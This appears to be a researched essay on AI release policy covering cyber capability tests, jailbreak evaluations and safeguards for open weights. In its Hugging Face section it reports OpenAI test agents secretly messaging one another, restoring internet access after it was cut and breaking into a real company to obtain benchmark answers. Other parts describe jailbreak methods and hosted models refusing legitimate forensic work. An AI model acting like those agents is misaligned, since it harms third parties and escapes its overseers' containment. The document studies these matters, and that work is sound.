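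Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed a 15-hour intrusion, though the break-in at Hugging Face a few months earlier had continued over a weekend.

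The results show what someone could do with an equally capable model that has no working safeguards, such as a stolen copy or an open-weight model retrained to comply. They show much less about what an ordinary subscriber to GPT-6.2 Astra could do, so they are more relevant to a decision to publish weights than to a decision to sell hosted access.

A second evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found a large but less complete advance. It tested whether models could discover unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, called Elite.

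At $168 an attempt, a hospital could have a model attack its network every month and fix the weaknesses it finds. A criminal could also attack a hundred hospitals for less than $17,000 and would need only one to be vulnerable. Cheap attacks favour whichever side can act on the results, and a criminal can act without an IT department's approval. The NCSC responded to the test by telling organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. In the earlier example, this means cutting p drastically, but a hospital that has to test each update on its medical equipment will struggle to follow the advice.

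### What attackers have done with AI so far

Real attackers are already using AI, though mostly in less impressive ways. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited investigations by AI companies indicating that criminals and government-linked groups were using AI tools in their operations. In September there was still no rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. In November the NCSC reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September.

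*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise largely to agentic attack frameworks, which direct an AI model through the steps of breaking into a system. Developers originally made these frameworks for security teams testing their own organisations' defences. The one attracting most attention, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Attackers run such frameworks with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to hosted models.

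Attackers thus get their models from both open and hosted sources. The NCSC gave no figure for either, so its account doesn't show how much of the increase would have happened without open weights. The frameworks are a clear case of defensive tools that attackers adopted once they could get them.

The NCSC also found that attackers were using AI to search for known kinds of weakness faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. A password that an employee left in a public file might have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy enough to be fairly easy to detect, though later frameworks may be quieter.

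This weakens the letter's argument a little, because a hospital needs staff time, not a frontier model, to change a leaked password or close an unused account. Holding back the strongest models also achieves less when cheaper ones are enough for many attacks. Limited release mainly defends against the kind of attack demonstrated in the December test, in which a model finds new routes into a network secured according to the usual advice.

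### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI models carried out such an attack on a real company, although no criminal was involved. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking abilities with a test called ExploitGym, which requires a model to exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left out its usual filters to measure their maximum ability. The models worked as agents on isolated computers with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory.

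OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later gave a detailed account. During training in May, agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory and found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service after an outage in early July, which erased the messages, but the people leading that work did not know how the agents had been using it. By 8 July the agents had restored both the message board and their internet access.

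OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. On 10 July one of them collected 14 Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed on the internet. The next day agents combined the credentials with previously unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processes datasets, and ran their own commands on its servers. By 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines and had taken credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud services.

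An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Most agents already had the correct answers to their tasks, but they had read online that the test would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not, so continuing the attack did not improve their scores.

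Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack from the defender's side. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion but could have done so sooner. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the system had ranked some alerts too low, so nobody connected them during the attack. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI recognised its part on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so.

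Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the intruder had done. It first tried hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours when it would normally have taken days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

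The case is a strong example for supporters of open release because Hugging Face could start GLM-5.2 without asking anyone's permission, in an emergency it could not schedule. Perrigo wrote that the company had needed the open model even to detect the intrusion, but in Hugging Face's own account, the refusals came during the later analysis. The safeguards therefore made the investigation harder but did not cause the delay in noticing the attack.

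The incident is weaker evidence that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Perrigo notes that open-weight models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the OpenAI models that carried out the attack. GLM-5.2 could still reconstruct what the OpenAI models had done. For this work, Hugging Face needed a competent model that would cooperate and could run on the company's own machines.

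Trusted access might have met part of that need. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for verified defenders after the attack. A company that had already passed the checks might have faced fewer refusals, but it would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company's servers. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model they can run themselves "vetted and ready before an incident", and said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, nonetheless called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

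Supporters of limited release can point out that the attacking models, running without their usual safeguards, found unknown flaws and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company with capable engineers. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon. If a criminal had used such a model to try to destroy data, Hugging Face might have suffered much more.

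But a stricter release policy would not have prevented this break-in, because the public never had access to the OpenAI model that led it. The attack happened during the kind of testing that supporters of limited release want every developer to do. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests would need to include rules for how developers contain the models during the tests.

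### Trials of biological uplift

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) measured biological uplift more realistically than a written test can. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from AI models. Both groups could use the internet. The tasks were harmless, but together they resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic code.

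About 5.2% of the novices with AI (four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it (five people). The difference was not statistically significant. Access to a model that could explain each procedure was not enough for most of these beginners to complete the whole sequence.

The models may still have helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for instance, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could have missed a difference that would matter a great deal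 if thousands of people tried.

In the terms of the earlier example, this is evidence that *a* was still long for beginners in mid-2025, because most of them could not overcome the practical difficulties even with the models' help. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might need help only with planning or one unfamiliar step, and about groups with more time, money and patience than the volunteers had.

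The models are also out of date. Participants used those available in mid-2025, and in cybersecurity the AI Security Institute saw models go from beating a weakly defended network to beating a well-protected one between April and December 2026. Progress in biology may be different, since better advice does not improve a person's manual skill. But a laboratory trial takes months to run and publish, so its results always describe an earlier generation of models. Developers who release a model in December 2026 can take some reassurance from Hong and colleagues that laboratory work is difficult, but very little about how much their own model would help.

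## Do the safeguards on hosted models hold?

The AI Security Institute switched off the models' safeguards before its December test, but a criminal with an ordinary subscription to GPT-6.2 Astra has to get past them. If that is easy, the subscription is nearly as dangerous as the model the institute tested, so the case for general access depends on how much time and skill a jailbreak takes.

No finite set of guardrails can block every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev of the American standards agency NIST proved this mathematically in June 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner. The proof does not establish whether an attacker will need an afternoon or a year to find a prompt that gets through. Anthropic's stated aim for Claude Fable 5 was to make jailbreaks either narrow, unlocking only one particular behaviour, or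 very expensive to produce, and to catch the successful ones through monitoring. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for a wide range of harmful requests.

### What refusal rates measure

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in tests of this kind other AI models write a fixed set of hostile prompts, and OpenAI counts how many the tested model refuses. The model is tested without the classifiers that surround it in ChatGPT, so a real attacker has more to overcome.

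The comparison with older models needs some care, because OpenAI told its attacking models to write prompts that would beat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. To check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise the attacks in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used for training. That is a sensible check, but a fixed list of prompts can't show what happens when an attacker tries something else after each refusal.

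If each attack on Astra had an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, Astra would withstand ten in a row about 41% of the time and twenty about 17% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because similar ones tend to fail together and an attacker may learn from each refusal. The provider may also close the account before the twentieth attempt. OpenAI therefore runs a second test in which the attacker adapts during a conversation, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt within a set budget. This is closer to the real problem because a criminal needs only one success. OpenAI says Astra improved on its predecessors in this test too.

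MLCommons, the benchmarking coalition, measures how much an attack changes a model's behaviour. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) first record the share of safe answers a model gives to a set of test prompts, then add publicly known jailbreaks and measure again with the same automated judges. The difference is the model's "Resilience Gap". A model that answers safely 95% of the time normally and 75% under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. A small gap can be misleading, because a model that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only five points but gives many more harmful answers than the first model.

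Goel and colleagues published a draft of the benchmark and tested only open-weight models, whose names they withheld. Researchers could use their method to compare hosted models, but their results are not evidence about the safeguards on Astra or Fable 5.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested hosted models. Its automated attackers made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get help with 7,826 harmful requests, and three other AI models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attackers that kept revising their approach. A high refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist a persistent attacker.

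### Tests by skilled attackers

Human experts have often needed only hours to break these safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent.

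According to CNAS, the institute also found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agentic work within days. Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if the institute's technique worked only for a limited range of requests. But a gang that wants to carry out one kind of attack may not need a universal jailbreak.

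Results like these go out of date quickly. By January 2026, testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. The next month the institute published a more powerful automated method for attacking closed models, so a provider relying on the January result would have had evidence only from a test against weaker attackers.

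Safeguards also differ between companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques against four frontier models and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper works at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers.

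The most detailed recent results are for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes attacks by three outside organisations on its cyber safeguards.

| Tester | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
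| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, 24 files with known flaws and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two dual-use questions and to none of the 100 harmful ones |

Trajectory Labs nevertheless reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was a repair its rules allowed, and that in the other ten, each piece of help Fable 5.1 gave was acceptable on its own. In four of those ten sessions, the testers got a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 added little, but a test of the weaker model alone would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's expectation.

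These results are much better than GPT-5.5's, though the testers and tasks were different. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs also worked under contract to Anthropic, and a well-funded criminal group could spend more than 74 hours. The results support the view that good safeguards can keep out impatient and unskilled attackers. They leave more doubt about patient attackers, whom the provider has to catch by monitoring accounts.

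### Misses and false refusals

A provider could miss fewer harmful requests by making its filters stricter, but it would also block more legitimate ones. In a hypothetical example, a hosted model receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would miss 10 harmful requests and block about 100,000 legitimate ones. About 99% of the requests it blocked would be legitimate.

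Typically, a classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the provider blocks requests that score above a chosen cut-off. The hospital's engineer and the criminal ask for similar things, so their scores overlap. If the provider lowers the cut-off to catch five of the ten missed requests, it might wrongly flag 0.5% of legitimate requests instead of 0.1%. That would block another 400,000 legitimate requests, or 80,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. This ratio tends to rise as the provider lowers the cut-off further, because the harmful requests that still get through are the ones that look most innocent.

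Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, and calls this its safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Resilient Cyber's author set off the filter by asking Fable 5 to help find recent research for an article on jailbreaks. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer, though from a weaker model.

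Tests of Fable 5.1 show the same trade-off on a broader set of topics, including drugs and violence. Adding the written instructions that Anthropic gives the model in its consumer app raised the share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, but it also raised the refusal rate for benign requests from zero to 0.34%. The trade-off looks worthwhile, since harmful responses to harmful requests fell from more than 5% to less than 0.5%.

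A provider can reduce both misses and false refusals if it finds a better way to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. Fable 5.1's cyber filter works in two stages. A probe of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens every request, and a separate language model examines the requests it flags. In the invented example, the first stage might flag 998 of the 1,000 harmful requests, along with a million legitimate ones. If the second stage then blocked 995 of those harmful requests and 50,000 of the legitimate ones, the provider would have halved both its misses and its false refusals.

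There is some evidence of real progress of this kind. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive programming than Fable 5, and in Anthropic's tests it resisted an automated attacker about equally well. But Anthropic had also changed its rules to let every user look for flaws in source code, so some requests got through because they were now allowed, rather than because the safeguards recognised harmless requests more accurately.

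OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. That result comes from tests without the model's outer safeguards, which can still interrupt legitimate work, so users may not see fewer interruptions.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The hardest test of a hosted model's safeguards in 2026 came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, at the same time, but only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the US government.

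On 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an export control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model anywhere, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, used a script that recorded the cut-off at 9:59 pm.

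The government said little publicly about the danger. According to CNAS, it described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also wrote that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. In CNAS's account, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. CNAS believed the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

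Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. It said that the directive gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. In the demonstration it had seen, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that if every company had to recall a product over such a jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no company's safeguards could meet that standard. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

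Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reports that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the earlier statement did not mention. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin and had given nobody access to the hacking abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

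If those tests were sound, criminals gained nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and named the models it had used. The government has not published comparable evidence for the opposite view. Officials could still reasonably have worried on 12 June that a technique that worked on minor flaws would soon work on major ones, because nobody had yet had time to check.

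The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted ordinary programming more often. Anthropic said that government testers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Because the safeguards had changed, the decision to restore access does not show that the government had come to see the original jailbreak as harmless.

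The withdrawal took less than five hours, which would have been impossible with published weights. It also cut off every legitimate user for more than two weeks, including people who had never asked the model about security. A hospital that had built its defences around Fable 5 would have had to switch models that evening.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, companies and governments had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (no severity) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

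An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do the same with existing tools | The output is as good as an expert's, or makes experts much faster |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second attempt |
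| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level but cannot lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak. When the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

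Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. The same jailbreak would have received a higher rating in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, because it would have given attackers something new.

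Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak Amazon reported would rate CJS-0 or close to it. To justify a higher rating, the government would have had to show that Fable 5 did something that other available models could not. The scale would not have made the two sides agree, but with it they would have known to start by comparing Fable 5 with those models.

When jailbreaks are rated by what they add to existing tools, one that unlocks the same dangerous ability gets a lower rating as the available models improve, even though criminals as a group have become more capable. Bengio and colleagues noted the same problem with rating new models. A low rating is therefore a good reason not to withdraw a particular model, but it doesn't show that the overall danger is small.

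Resilient Cyber mainly objects that the scale leaves out where the model is deployed. A jailbroken chatbot that answers customers' questions can do much less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and partly inspired Anthropic's proposal, has had the same problem. Organisations used its ratings for years to decide what to repair first, although they do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine.

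In June, CNAS proposed that American agencies apply a different set of four axes. One of them, depth, records whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a long conversation or while the model acts as an agent for hours. Depth matters a good deal because a break-in takes many steps, but Anthropic's scale doesn't score it separately.

By September, Anthropic was using its four-axis scale, which it calls an early draft, to report that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of the scale's five levels, so the report does not rule out jailbreaks at the lower four. On the same day, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system but did not say whether it would adopt Anthropic's.

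Resilient Cyber also doubts that companies should own the scale others use to judge their models, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, own it. The author helped found OWASP's project for scoring AI flaws, so the recommendation is not neutral. But companies do have a conflict of interest, because rating a jailbreak as minor lets them avoid bad publicity and perhaps another suspension.

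### Reporting a jailbreak

A rating is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that researchers often have no safe way to report one. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

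Google argues that such programmes are unsuitable because jailbreaks take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix, and it asks users to report bad answers through its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the technique behind it, and they got no acknowledgement. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper had emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply.

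OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that get their models to help with biological, chemical and similar weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements have a good purpose, because criminals could use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. But Anthropic's forbids participants to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without its consent, and secrecy after the repair protects the company's reputation more than the public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the agreements also do not clearly let a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

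The companies also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria that researchers cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers have a reason to understate what they find, and that fear of lawsuits may lead some to ignore reports, since a written record of a known danger could help a plaintiff. They do not show that any company has done this deliberately.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids several of these problems. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding at a time coordinated with Anthropic. The programme offers no payment, and Anthropic set it up only after the government suspended the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same arrangement for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, where they think the companies have faced less outside pressure.

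They also want developers to publish their grading criteria, let independent experts hear appeals, and limit non-disclosure agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. Eventually, an independent clearing house would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected company at once and publish how long each took to respond. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the centre, but companies can still choose whether to respond.

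## Can open-weight models be made safe enough to release?

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from everyone and bring it back with a new classifier. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone with the weights can keep running their copy and train away the model's refusals.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of users, from ordinary people who run a model as they find it to organisations with the resources of an AI developer. Most attackers don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because if one skilled team strips out its refusals and publishes the result, everybody else can download that version. A safeguard that stops 99 attackers out of 100 may therefore fail completely once the hundredth shares the modified model.

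Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues note that further training on harmless data can erode a model's refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model to write discharge letters may make it less safe without noticing. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards affects dangerous capabilities more in larger models. A developer who wants to publish a powerful model's weights therefore needs safeguards that survive retraining, or a model that lacks the dangerous capabilities.

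### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers can filter dangerous documents out of the training data, and this safeguard remains in place after the weights are public. To test how well it resists retraining, researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data without text on dual-use biology. They then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas safeguards added after the main training have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences available, and the studies they cite found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

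Mild filtering of training data may achieve little. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological text and roughly halved the data it used from several biology collections. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing requests, they did about equally well on biology tests.

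Users can still give the model information it lacks or let it search for that information. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology, much of the improvement came from teaching it to use a web browser better.

Thinking Machines expects filtering to suit biology because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which reagents work under which conditions, that a model can't easily deduce. Hacking depends more on general skill. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss mostly failed at hacking because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or stopped too early. A developer who fixes these weaknesses to improve a model's programming will probably also make it better at hacking, whatever documents they filtered out.

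### Training that resists later changes

Other researchers try to make the safeguards harder to remove. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights until the simulated attack makes little progress. Ideally, removing the safeguards would then cost almost as much as training a new model.

Nobody has yet found a reliable way to make open-weight models safe enough to release. Tse and colleagues report that methods for making a model forget a subject have tended to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers have undone some of the best of these methods by training the model on as few as ten examples unrelated to the subject. Some tests have also made safeguards look more durable than they were. Safeguards in published weights have to withstand techniques that people invent years later, because the developer cannot replace them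 as it could on a hosted model.

Tse and colleagues also mention research on encrypting a model's parameters so that nobody can run or modify it without authorisation. No one has demonstrated this on a frontier model. Encryption would also mean that someone again decides who can use the model, which many supporters of open weights want to avoid.

### Modules that a developer can remove

In July 2026, researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic published a training method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*). It gives each layer of the model a small module for every sensitive subject, alongside the main part that handles everything else. The method is meant to collect dangerous knowledge in these modules during training so that the developer can remove it afterwards.

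When the model trains on a virology text, the main part and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but it updates the main part on only some of these texts, about half in the principal experiment, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. When the model trains on general text, the developer sometimes switches on a random module too, so that the main part learns to work with or without one. The developer can then delete the virology module before publishing the weights, or keep it in a hosted model for verified virologists.

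Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They used a compute ratio to measure how much knowledge of a subject remained after its removal. For virology, this is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict virology texts as well as the altered model does. A ratio of 0.6 means that the altered model predicts these texts only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

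GRAM performed nearly as well as five separately filtered models with about a fifth as much training. When Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind as the models grew. When half the training data had no subject labels, GRAM did much better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 for the removed subjects compared with filtering's 0.85. This is encouraging because no developer can correctly label every dangerous document in a huge collection. Roland and colleagues suspect that once a module starts to specialise in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology texts.

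But the researchers tested the method against a weak attacker. They tried to restore each removed subject with about half a million tokens, although the module had originally learned from about 40 million, and they expect a larger effort to recover some of the ability. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, so the results show that a model became worse at predicting such papers but don't show that it became unable to break into a network.

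In the statement Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

### What hosting companies can do

Once the weights are public, the companies that distribute and run the model have most of the remaining control. Tse and colleagues suggest that these companies check users' identities and monitor what users do.

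Amazon released its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use it through Amazon's cloud service or download it from Hugging Face. Amazon can close the account of a cloud customer who uses Ergo to attack a hospital, but that customer can download the same model and carry on.

Hosting companies have more influence over how a very large model is used, because few criminals own machines that can run it. Inkling, for example, has 975 billion parameters, according to Willison (2026). Anyone who rents the machines must go through a cloud company, which could ask who they are. However, a company that rents out bare machines may not know which model a customer is running, and some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

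Sites that distribute models can refuse to host copies modified to no longer refuse harmful requests. But they would first have to recognise these copies, and Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions on an original model often disappear when users upload modified versions. Developers can also hide identifying marks in the weights that help investigators trace a copy to its source. Skilled users can defeat these marks, so they are more useful for investigating careless criminals than for preventing attacks.

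### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Since none of these methods is reliable yet, a developer needs to know what its model could do without any safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company studied whether attackers could retrain the larger of the two models to reach its "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Before release, it also studied whether making that model available would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

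Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of more than $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it for biology on tasks that included searching the web and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and for cybersecurity on 264 hacking puzzles.

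They compared the retrained model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In biology, they also compared it with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better | About the same as the best |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better |
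| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

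OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this retraining. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues thought the release would add little, if anything, to what people could do in biology with open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

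The comparisons with other models have errors in both directions. OpenAI did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. But it also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as a rough guide to what attackers might get from a hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting up their requests. If o3's safeguards worked fairly well, attackers had less help available than this comparison suggests, and gpt-oss would have added more to it.

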